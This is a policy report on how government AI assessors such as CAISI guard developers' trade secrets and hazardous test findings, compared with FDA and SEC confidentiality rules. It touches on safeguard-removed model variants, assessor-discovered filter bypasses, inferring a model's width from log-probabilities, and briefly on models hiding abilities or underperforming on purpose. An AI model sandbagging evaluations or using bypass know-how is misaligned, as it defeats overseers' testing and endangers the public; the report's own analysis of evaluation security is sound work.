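# How government AI assessors protect developers' trade secrets and dangerous test results

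## What a government assessor holds and what could leak

Several governments now test advanced AI models, often before the public can use them. In this report, an assessor is a government body that does this testing, or a contractor working for one, and a developer is the company that built the model. To test a model properly, an assessor needs things that the developer shows to almost nobody else, including versions of the model with refusals removed, details of how the safety filters work, and sometimes access to the model's internal states. The tests also produce new information, some of which is dangerous in itself. For example, a transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent could endanger the public if it leaked.

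So an assessor must protect both the developer's secrets and its own. It relies on a patchwork of trade-secret statutes, exemptions from freedom-of-information law, the classification system for national-security information, private contracts, and the engineering of the computers that run the tests.

### The assessors and their agreements

The main civilian assessor in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in line with an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, has agencies write "super intelligence"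 instead of "artificial intelligence". The center's most recent agreements with developers use the name CAISI.

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence agency, leads a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked with CAISI to examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

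CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with five developers. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covered major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them in August 2024. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI and the first two developers had also renegotiated their agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security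 specialists that CAISI convenes.

NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Some testing will probably happen elsewhere, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* implies that none will. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations", so other agencies presumably have a large part in the classified work.

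Neither of NIST's two announcements includes confidentiality terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what CAISI promised the five companies about their secrets, or what it would owe them if it broke that promise.

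It has also become harder to tell who might read the files. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. A few weeks earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there. Neither account describes any transfer of developers' material, but a company that signed with a standards institute in 2024 might reasonably ask who can now see its information.

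### What is in the files

The most valuable thing a developer can hand over is the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer, including by training it to stop refusing requests. An assessor can do a great deal without a copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assessor can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The assessor then holds a credential, such as a password, a key or an account. Classified testing might require a copy of the model inside the classified network, because such networks normally have no connection to the public internet. NIST's announcement leaves open how CAISI and the developers arrange this.

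A safeguard-removed variant is a version of the model that lacks some or all of the public version's refusals and filters. Architecture and training information covers the model's size, how its parts fit together, which data the developer chose and how it cleaned them. Transcripts record what the assessor asked and what the model answered, and the assessor computes scores from them. The assessor also has its own test questions to protect. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. Scale's Max Fenkell told the outlet that such a test works only if the models have never seen the data.

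| What the assessor holds | Who supplied or created it | Who is hurt by a leak | Can anyone undo the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Developer; also the public, if the model has dangerous abilities | No. Nobody can recall a copy |
| Credentials | Developer | Developer; also the public, if they open a safeguard-removed variant | Yes, by revoking them, though whatever the intruder has already taken is gone |
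| Safeguard-removed variant, reached through an interface | Developer | Mainly the public | Partly. The developer can close the access but cannot take back the answers |
| Architecture and training information | Developer, or the assessor by inference | Developer | No, though its value fades as methods change |
| Safeguard details and known flaws | Both | The public and the developer | Partly. The developer can repair the flaw |
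| Transcripts | Assessor and model | The public, if the answers are dangerous; the developer's reputation | No |
| Scores | Assessor | Mainly the developer; a high score also tells thieves which model to steal | No |
| Unpublished test questions | Assessor or its contractor | Assessor, whose later scores mean less | No. It has to write new ones |

The distinction that matters most for test design is between a credential and a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that disable themselves, which limits how long a stolen password is useful, but nothing limits how long a stolen copy of the weights is useful. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate AI agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. According to The Vanguard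 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to watch for any channel through which someone could copy weights or run the model unmonitored. Unmonitored use is easy to overlook, but a person who spends an hour alone with a variant whose safeguards have been removed may get all the help they wanted without copying the weights.

### Trade secrets and hazardous findings

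That table includes both trade secrets and hazardous findings, which pose different problems. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes care to keep secret. It belongs to the developer, and the harm from losing it is mainly commercial. A hazardous finding is a test result, transcript or method whose release would help someone cause serious harm. The assessor often created it, and a leak would hurt people outside the arrangement between the developer and the assessor.

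A developer might tell an assessor how it selects, filters and mixes its training data, which Charnock and colleagues list among the things that competitors could replicate. A rule that forbids officials to disclose what a company gave them in confidence fits this case well, because there is a submitter (the company), a document, and a rival who would profit from reading it.

Now suppose that the assessor's staff discover a way of wording requests so that the model's filter lets through questions about chemical weapons. The company did not submit this; the staff worked it out themselves, so a rule about submitted information may not reach it. Its commercial value is doubtful too, because no rival needs it to build a better product. And a trade secret's owner can always agree to publication. If the developer were to consent, perhaps because it had stopped selling the model, a rule built on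 the owner's interest would have nothing more to protect, while the method might still work on other companies' models. (A rule written only for dangerous information would fail the other way round, since the recipe for the training data would help few attackers.)

Something close to the second case has happened. NIST (2025) reported in September 2025 that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had identified security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had since published posts about the resulting improvements. A flaw in a safeguard is most dangerous after someone finds it and before the developer fixes it. Once it is fixed, the public may benefit from reading about it. No similar event ends the need to keep a training recipe secret. An assessor that files both under "company confidential" will probably guard the flaw too loosely at first and then for longer than necessary.

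Some records contain both trade secrets and dangerous information. A developer's own test transcripts, for example, can include details about specific pathogens and about the proprietary software the developer wrapped around the model to get better results.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an assessor holds depends on how much access the developer gives it. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels, each a combination of access to the model, information about it, and time. They wrote with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in mind. The code requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves that word vague.

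Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access, meaning the assessor sends prompts and reads the answers. The assessor also gets the model's written-out reasoning, snapshots from earlier in training, a variant without harmlessness training, and the ability to switch off the safety filters. The developer supplies the model's standing instructions, a description of the filters, and an outline of sensitive topics in the training data. The assessor has at least 20 business days. That is enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and form a rough idea of the worst the model can do, but an assessor can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, and black-box testing has proved unreliable for finding hidden backdoors.

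At Access Level 2 (AL2), the assessor can also train the model further on data it chooses, which can draw out abilities that prompting misses. It sees how the filters respond and the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. If the model would produce a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, an assessor that only samples answers needs about 100,000 attempts to see it once. With log-probabilities, the assessor can calculate the chance of that answer directly by adding up the values for its fragments.

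The same numbers can reveal part of a model's architecture, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 work that the taxonomy cites. At each step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the *V* fragments in its vocabulary, and *V* is usually much larger than *d*. The lists of scores therefore all lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, however many prompts one tries. An assessor can collect more than *d* complete lists, stack them into a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent rows. The rank is usually *d*, the width of the model, so the assessor's logs now contain a figure the developer never disclosed. (Log-probabilities differ from the raw scores by one constant per prompt, which can add at most one to the rank.)

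Access Level 3 (AL3) is white-box access. The assessor can read and change the model's internal states, train it toward any objective, and examine the filters separately from the model. It receives a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's full internal test reports and the thresholds at which the filters act, and it has more than 20 business days. This level gives the assessor the best chance of catching a model that hides an ability or underperforms on purpose, but also of reconstructing parts of the model, in the extreme case even its weights. According to the taxonomy, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

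The risk to trade secrets rises steadily from AL1 to AL3, but the levels are a poor guide to the risk to the public. Even AL1 includes a model variant without refusals, which is probably the most useful item for someone who wants help with an attack. A developer that grants only AL1 therefore protects its architecture fairly well but still gives the assessor access to a hazardous system.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" today and unlikely to pose significant security risks, but elsewhere in the paper they write that this depth of model access brings "more significant security risks". The two statements are consistent only if the safeguards they recommend, such as interfaces, nondisclosure agreements and separation of duties, work as well for AI as they say similar measures do in other industries. They were also writing about outside evaluators in general, and a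 government assessor that tests five competitors is a more valuable target than a firm that tests one. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about federal systems that accumulate sensitive model details.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a) tells the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this lets one official both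 set the standard and judge who meets it, and proposes that federally funded research centers such as MITRE check the work. These checks might well catch errors, but they would also give more organizations information that could leak.

Subsection (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, which may come well before any public release. The American order's 30-day maximum contains about 21 working days, which is roughly the shortest period that Charnock and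 colleagues put in their lowest level.

Under subsection (c), the section cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this would leave a gap in coverage if a major developer did so. It also mentions that the administration has used other means, such as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that know this may feel less free to refuse than the text suggests.

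A single clause protects developers. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order defines none of these terms. On an ordinary reading, confidentiality and nondisclosure concern who may see the material and whom they may tell, cybersecurity concerns intruders, and insider risk concerns staff who abuse their legitimate access. "Use" may turn out to be the most contentious term. The agency that leads the assessment also has hacking missions, and the clause does not settle whether the agency could use, in its own operations, a model it received for testing. The clause also contains no duty to return or delete anything on day 31.

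The clause also applies only to the 30-day access, so it does not expressly protect what a developer submits earlier, when asking whether an unfinished model meets the threshold. Section 3 barely addresses hazardous findings. The benchmarking process is classified, and agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section has no rule specifically for a dangerous transcript or a working bypass.

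The framework may fill these gaps. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and its text is now the subject of a lawsuit. Even a generous framework would get little legal force from the order behind it, because section 5(c) says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its employees. A developer whose weights leaked from a federal system would therefore have to seek a remedy under a contract or a statute.

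## How the FDA keeps manufacturers' secrets

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has kept industrial secrets since 1938. A drug company has to tell the agency how it makes its product, in enough detail for a competitor to copy much of it. An AI assessor holds similarly sensitive information with far less legal protection, so this section follows one drug application through the FDA to show what protects the company at each step.

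Suppose a small company has developed a tablet and buys the active ingredient from a supplier that has a secret way of purifying it. The company applies to the FDA to start human trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA will not disclose that the application exists unless someone has already made that public.

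If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application, which covers the formula, the manufacturing steps, the tests that catch a bad batch, and the results of the animal and human studies. The application also includes a summary, which must be about as detailed as a scientific journal article, according to the regulation that CustomsMobile reprints. The FDA can later use the summary in the public document that explains an approval, so the company writes it knowing that outsiders may read it.

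### What counts as a trade secret

The FDA's disclosure rules are in part 20 of title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Public Information*, as of August 2026). Section 20.61 protects two kinds of company information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make trade commodities, that results from innovation or substantial effort, and that relates directly to production. Confidential commercial information is a broader category that covers valuable business data of a type companies customarily hold in strict confidence. In the example, the purification method is a trade secret, while the price of the ingredient is confidential commercial information.

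This definition of a trade secret is much narrower than the usual one and comes from a lawsuit. Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organization, had asked the FDA for clinical data on artificial lenses implanted in the eye, and the FDA withheld some of it as trade secrets. The FDA relied on the *Restatement of Torts*, a digest of the common law, whose definition covers nearly any information that gives a business an edge over its competitors. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that definition. Lawyers had developed it for disputes between businesses, such as those over departing employees, and it suited the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) badly. FOIA lists trade secrets and confidential commercial information separately, and if almost everything valuable were a trade secret, the second category would cover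 little. The FDA later adopted the court's definition in its own regulation.

If a court accepted a model as a trade commodity, the recipe for its training data would probably pass the court's test, because it is a process for making a product. A model's score on a chemistry test probably would not pass, because it resembles the lens data. Section 20.61 also protects only information "submitted or divulged" to the agency, so it would not cover a bypass that the assessor's own staff discovered.

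Under section 20.27, stamping pages "confidential" does not oblige the FDA to keep them secret, and under section 20.28 the FDA can promise confidentiality only through a published regulation. But if the company has formally designated records as confidential in writing, the FDA must make reasonable efforts to tell it when someone requests them and the FDA thinks it may have to release them. The company then has 10 working days to object. If the FDA overrules the objection, the company has five more working days to get a court order. The designation expires after 10 years.

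The company also can't take back the records it submits, because section 20.29 prohibits withdrawing records from the FDA's files. Many AI developers would find that alarming, especially if the records included model weights.

### Two laws that bind the staff

Two criminal laws back up these rules. Section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 331(j)) is specific to the FDA's work, while the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) applies across the federal government.

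| | Section 301(j) | Trade Secrets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any person | Federal officers and employees, and a few others, such as private-sector staff on assignment to an agency |
| What it protects | Methods and processes that qualify as trade secrets, if the government obtained them under listed provisions of the Act | Trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work and apparatus, plus certain financial and statistical data |
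| What it forbids | Revealing the secret outside the FDA's parent department, or using it to one's own advantage | Disclosing the information in any way "not authorized by law" |
| Main exceptions | Courts hearing cases under the Act, Congress, contractors who need the information, and certain foreign governments | Any disclosure that a statute or a valid regulation authorizes |
| Maximum penalty | One year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or three years and $10,000 for a repeat offense or intent to defraud or mislead (general sentencing law allows larger fines) | One year in prison and a fine; the offender must also lose the job |

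In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it and the agency followed the proper procedure. The FDA could therefore, in principle, write a rule allowing it to disclose some confidential commercial information. Section 301(j) has no such general exception, so Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could publish the supplier's purification method.

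Section 301(j) does not protect a developer that deals with CAISI, because CAISI does not collect information under the drug laws. The Trade Secrets Act covers CAISI's employees, but it forbids disclosure and does not mention use. The act would therefore probably not stop an intelligence agency from using a test model in its own hacking operations, and Executive Order 14409 does not clearly rule that out either.

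The criminal penalties are also light compared with the value of a leading AI model. Prosecutors can sometimes use harsher laws, as they did when they convicted an FDA chemist of insider trading, but whether those laws apply depends on what the person did with the information.

### Who else may see the application

If the FDA wants outside help reviewing the tablet, Part 20 lets it show confidential material to consultants, advisory committees and contractors, for use only in their work with the agency. A contractor must first sign an agreement to follow the FDA's security precautions. Where appropriate, the agreement covers who may have access, how the contractor stores and copies the material, whether it may hire subcontractors, how it destroys waste, and how long it may keep the material.

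Section 20.90 also subjects contractors to the same legal restrictions and penalties as FDA employees. This rule has a firm legal basis for manufacturing secrets, because section 301(j) applies to any person. Its basis is weaker for other commercial information, because the Trade Secrets Act does not list ordinary contractors and an agency normally cannot extend a criminal statute by regulation. An AI assessor that hires a private testing firm would face the same problem, and would probably have to rely on its contract with the firm to keep that information secret.

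The rules for other governments depend on which kind of information the FDA wants to share:

- **Confidential commercial information.** A state or foreign agency must show in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose it without the company's written permission or the FDA's confirmation that it is no longer confidential. The FDA then needs a reason to share, usually the company's consent or a benefit to public health.
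- **Manufacturing trade secrets.** The regulation requires the company's express written authorization. It makes an exception for visiting government scientists who need the secret for a joint review or training, if they work on the FDA's premises, sign a confidentiality commitment and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. The FDA keeps physical control of the documents. Since 2012, a separate statute has also allowed the FDA to share some such secrets with foreign governments that the department has certified.

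Other federal agencies must agree in writing not to pass the records on without the FDA's permission, and they can receive manufacturing trade secrets only as far as the statutes allow. But the FDA must give a congressional committee any record that its chair requests on committee business.

CAISI works with other agencies and with UK AISI, and from the outside it seems to share information more freely than the FDA does. If it followed the FDA's rules, it would need written assurances from UK AISI before sending it a developer's commercial information, and the developer's written permission before sending anything about how the developer trains its models.

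### What approval makes public

Until the FDA approves the tablet, section 314.430 keeps nearly everything about the application secret. The agency does not confirm that the application exists unless someone has already disclosed or acknowledged it. Even then, the FDA releases no data from it before approval, with one exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for public discussion of a specific pending issue, for example at an advisory committee meeting. The restriction was still in force in December 2025, when the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, compiled the table in its *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) contains a matching rule for biological products.

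Once the FDA approves a drug, the public can get summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, a list of active ingredients, and much of the correspondence between the company and the FDA. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must also post its main review documents within 30 days of approval. The full safety and effectiveness data usually stay secret until, for example, a generic competitor could lawfully enter the market or the company gives up on the product. The manufacturing process, production and sales figures, and the exact quantities in the formula generally remain secret.

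Keeping an application's existence secret would suit AI testing, because a developer that asks the NSA whether an unfinished model is a covered frontier model reveals that it has a model that might qualify. That information would interest both rivals and thieves. The rule on abandoned products would be a poor fit, since a way to bypass a shelved model's safeguards may still work on other models.

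### Drug master files

The supplier in the example has a problem of its own. The FDA cannot judge the tablet without knowing how the supplier purifies the ingredient, and the supplier does not want to tell the tablet company, which might start making the ingredient itself or take the method to a cheaper factory. The FDA's solution is the drug master file, under 21 CFR 314.420. It works like this:

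1. The supplier files a full description of its process directly with the FDA. The agency does not approve or reject the file, and normally does not review it until an application depends on it.
2. The supplier writes a letter authorizing the tablet company to refer to the file. It also keeps a list of authorized companies in the file. If the authorization covers only certain products, the list must name them, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires.
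3. The tablet company puts the letter in its own application, in place of the description it has never seen.
4. An FDA reviewer reads the master file while judging the tablet. If there is a fault in the process, the FDA gives the supplier the details and tells the tablet company only that the file has a deficiency.
5. If the supplier changes its process, it updates the file and notifies every company that relies on the changed information.

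A tablet company with permission to refer to a master file can still read only what the FDA's ordinary disclosure rules would allow.

An AI version would be useful where one company builds on another's model. For example, a hospital-software firm might adapt a large developer's model to read X-rays. The assessor would need to know whether the firm's test images were already in the model's training data, which would make the test results meaningless. If the developer did not want to show the firm its training data, it could file a description of the data with the assessor, perhaps with a searchable index, and give the firm a letter of authorization. The assessor would run the comparison and tell the firm only whether any images matched. A company that sells training data could use the same arrangement to keep its methods secret from its customers. A developer could also file its architecture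 once instead of explaining it again for every product built on the model.

But a master file only protects a company's secrets from other companies. The company still has to trust the government with everything, and in most testing of advanced models, the developer is worried about the government's security. For the X-ray case, it might be better if the developer kept the index and let the assessor send queries to it.

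The comparison is even weaker for model weights, because they are already the finished product. Someone who steals a description of a purification process still needs a factory, skilled staff and some way of selling the product. Architecture fits the master file fairly well, because someone who steals a description of it also still needs a great deal, including data and computing power.

A reviewer can also conclude less from a file about an AI model than from one about a drug ingredient. Chemists can compare the supplier's process with the impurities in a sample of the ingredient, and they have agreed limits for many of those impurities. Nobody has comparable limits for training data. A reviewer might read a complete and honest description of how a developer built a model and still have little idea whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The assessor could use the file to decide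 where to look, but would still have to test the model.

### The publication of rejection letters

If the FDA decides it cannot approve the tablet in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. For most of its history, the agency kept these letters confidential if the drug had not been approved. Josh Morrison recounts in *An Incomplete Response* (Life Science Leader, 2026) that in 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing them, but industry objected and the agency did not act. Companies continued to describe their rejections themselves. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, about 14 percent.

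The FDA changed course in July 2025 and put more than 200 rejection letters from the previous decade online, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. Some rejection letters had been available before, but readers had to look for them drug by drug. The bigger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. The collection had grown to nearly 350 by May 2026, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. The FDA promised to remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but leave in the companies' names, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*.

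Investors mostly liked the policy. One analyst told BioSpace about a company that had called the FDA's reasons for a rejection unclear, though the letters showed the agency had been clear and consistent.

Drug companies had a strong legal objection because section 314.430 still said the opposite. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed company. The petition counted 127 letters about unapproved applications, including at least 36 about applications whose existence had not been disclosed before, according to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*. It also listed confidential details that the FDA had failed to remove. The petitioner wanted the agency to stop publishing the letters, or at least to warn companies and give them 10 days to object. Companies already get a similar warning under section 20.61 when a member of the public requests their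 records, but the FDA was publishing these letters on its own initiative, without a request. Capricor Therapeutics, whose letter was in the September batch, complained that it got no advance notice, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reported.

The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters that April. On July 10, days after confirming the pause, it posted 14 more, then told Fierce Biotech that it would keep publishing "appropriately redacted" letters, according to the outlet's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters as controversial policy resumes*. The agency also plans to strengthen the policy's legal basis with a rule that would give the commissioner more power to release letters and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) gave October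 as the expected date for the proposal. Before leaving in May, Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the policy, had also asked Congress to write it into the Act.

The FDA has continued to publish rejection letters erratically. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. Yet by December 2 the agency had posted two rejection letters from that month (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*). One went to Capricor and was the company's second rejection. The FDA also issued a public statement alleging serious problems with Capricor's trial data. Capricor disputes this, and its chief executive says the FDA has admitted that the statement wrongly said the company had a chance to respond, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*.

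The FDA made its negative judgments about companies' products public by announcement, before changing the regulation that companies had relied on. These judgments are the closest thing it has to an AI assessor's test results. It did not claim a right to publish manufacturing secrets, which section 301(j) still protects. A developer that relies on an assessor's policy, or even on its regulations, therefore risks having a later administration publish unflattering results.

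Publishing also takes skilled work. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he decided against releasing the letters because of the staff time redaction would take, not because industry objected. CAISI would have to do similar work on its small budget, and it could not rely on the FDA's list of what to remove. A working method for getting nerve-agent instructions out of a model may contain no trade secrets, confidential commercial information or personal details, so a redactor following that list would leave it in.

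## How the SEC handles confidential filings and trading code

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates America's stock and bond markets, also collects information that rivals would pay for, such as how a hedge fund picks its trades. While the FDA's regulations specify in advance much of what it will keep secret, a company usually has to ask the SEC for secrecy, and the SEC decides whether to grant it only when an outsider asks to see the record.

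### Asking for secrecy under Rule 83

The default procedure is Rule 83 (17 CFR 200.83), which readers can find in eCFR's *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act*. SEC's *Confidential Treatment Procedure Under Rule 83* (2017) explains that it applies to examinations, inspections and investigations, and wherever the agency has no more specific procedure. Suppose an SEC examiner asks a hedge fund for a memo about its trading strategy:

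1. The fund separates the memo from its other papers and marks each page "Confidential Treatment Requested by", followed by its name and an identifying number. It attaches a written request for secrecy and sends a copy of the request, without the memo, to the SEC's FOIA office. If the examiner wants the memo on the spot, the fund can ask for secrecy then and put the request in writing within 30 days.
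2. The SEC keeps the request and makes no decision.
3. If someone asks for the memo under FOIA, the FOIA office checks whether it has other grounds for withholding it. If it finds none, it gives the fund 10 calendar days to justify secrecy. The fund has to explain which exemption applies, how disclosure would hurt it, how it has guarded the information, and how easily a competitor could get it elsewhere. The SEC may treat silence as a waiver.
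4. If the FOIA office still wants to release the memo, the fund can send further arguments and then appeal to the SEC's general counsel, with 10 days for each. If the appeal fails, the SEC releases the memo 10 days later unless the fund sues. A lawsuit normally puts the release on hold until the court decides.
5. The request lapses after 10 years unless the fund renews it.

Requesting confidentiality matters more at the SEC than at the FDA, whose regulation protects manufacturing secrets whether or not the company marked them confidential. If a company never asked for confidential treatment, the SEC presumes that it has waived any interest in secrecy, although staff may contact the company to check. A company that follows every step of Rule 83 gets a warning and a chance to argue against disclosure, but no right to secrecy. FOIA determines whether the information stays confidential.

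An AI assessor could copy most of this procedure. The rule covers information that companies submit voluntarily, and an office with a small budget would not have to judge files that nobody requests. But the procedure would protect hazardous findings poorly, because it relies on a company to answer a letter within 10 days and to renew its request every 10 years, and a bankrupt developer would do neither. Like the FDA's rule, it also covers only what someone submits.

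### Examination reports and Form PF

Two kinds of SEC record have stronger protection. FOIA's Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that an agency uses to supervise financial institutions. Unlike the FDA's rule on submitted information, it covers what the examiners themselves write. A similar exemption for AI would cover a safeguard bypass that the assessor's staff discovered. CAISI does not supervise financial institutions, so it cannot use Exemption 8.

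Exemption 8 is broad enough to hide much less sensitive information. Angela Canterbury, then policy director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gave an example from 2010 in *Testimony of POGO's Angela Canterbury Before the House Committee on Financial Services*. The SEC had used the exemption to black out the name of an examination program in a report about retaliation against two employees who had criticized the program, even though the agency's inspector general had already published the name.

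Form PF is a confidential report in which advisers to larger private funds, including hedge funds, describe the funds' assets, borrowing and exposures. Congress protected it in section 204(b) of the Investment Advisers Act, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. The section exempts the reports from FOIA and says that nobody can compel the SEC to disclose them, with a few exceptions:

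- Congress can get the information if it agrees to keep it confidential.
- Other federal agencies and the industry's self-regulatory organizations can get it for purposes within their jurisdiction.
- The SEC must obey a federal court's order in a case that the SEC or the United States has brought.

The SEC also shares the reports with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that looks for threats to the whole financial system. Every agency that receives a report must keep it as confidential as the SEC does. No such condition applies when Congress receives examination records, because FOIA's exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress.

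The secrecy rule for Form PF is probably the better model for an assessor like CAISI, which works with evaluators from several other agencies, because it also binds each new holder of the information. But the rule applies to reports that the law requires companies to file, so Congress would have to write a version for companies that share information voluntarily.

### The rise and fall of section 929I

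Section 929I of the Dodd-Frank Act also gave the SEC a much broader secrecy power, which lasted eleven weeks. Nobody could compel the SEC to disclose records it had obtained by examining firms if it had obtained them for "surveillance, risk assessments, or other regulatory and oversight activities". Kaufman (2010), in *SEC FOIA Exemption*, quoted this text to the Senate and complained that it covered virtually everything the SEC received from the firms it regulated.

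The SEC had been asking for something similar since 2006. In *Legislative Proposals to Address Concerns Over the SEC's New Confidentiality Provision*, its chairman, Mary Schapiro (2010), told a House committee that firms worried about leaks had delayed examinations by refusing to hand over records promptly. She described two gaps in the law. First, no court had decided whether newer types of firm, such as credit rating agencies, were "financial institutions" under Exemption 8. Second, FOIA's exemptions don't protect records from a subpoena in a private lawsuit. If one firm sued another and demanded the SEC's files on its opponent, the SEC could argue only that the demand was irrelevant, too burdensome or barred by a common-law privilege.

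The backlash began with Fox Business, which was suing the SEC for records about Allen Stanford, a financier who had run a Ponzi scheme. The SEC's lawyers told Fox Business's side and the judge's clerk that section 929I might be another reason to withhold the records. Fox Business was the first to report on the new provision, and members of Congress introduced four bills to repeal it, according to CNNMoney's *SEC chief* (2010).

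Kaufman, a Democratic senator, accepted that hedge funds had good reason to guard their trading algorithms, which he compared to Coca-Cola's recipe, but he objected that section 929I protected routine market data just as strongly. Canterbury argued that the SEC had little need to persuade firms to cooperate, since it could subpoena their records and punish them for refusing. She also worried that the agency would use section 929I to hide its own failures. Gary Aguirre had lost his job as an SEC lawyer after complaining about interference in an insider-trading investigation. He used records he won in a FOIA lawsuit to get the case reopened, and it ended in a $28 million settlement. Aguirre believed that section 929I would have kept those records from him.

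Schapiro tried to save the provision with new guidance that prohibited staff from using it to protect the SEC or its employees, and told them to keep giving documents to private litigants who showed a "substantial need". Congress repealed it anyway through *Public Law 111–257* (2010), enacted on October 5, which also made every entity the SEC regulates, supervises or examines under the Securities Exchange Act a financial institution for the purposes of Exemption 8. That closed the first of Schapiro's gaps, but the second stayed open because the repeal also removed the SEC's power to refuse subpoenas from private litigants, as POGO's *Obama Signs SEC Secrecy Repeal into Law* points out. The repeal did not change the protection for Form PF.

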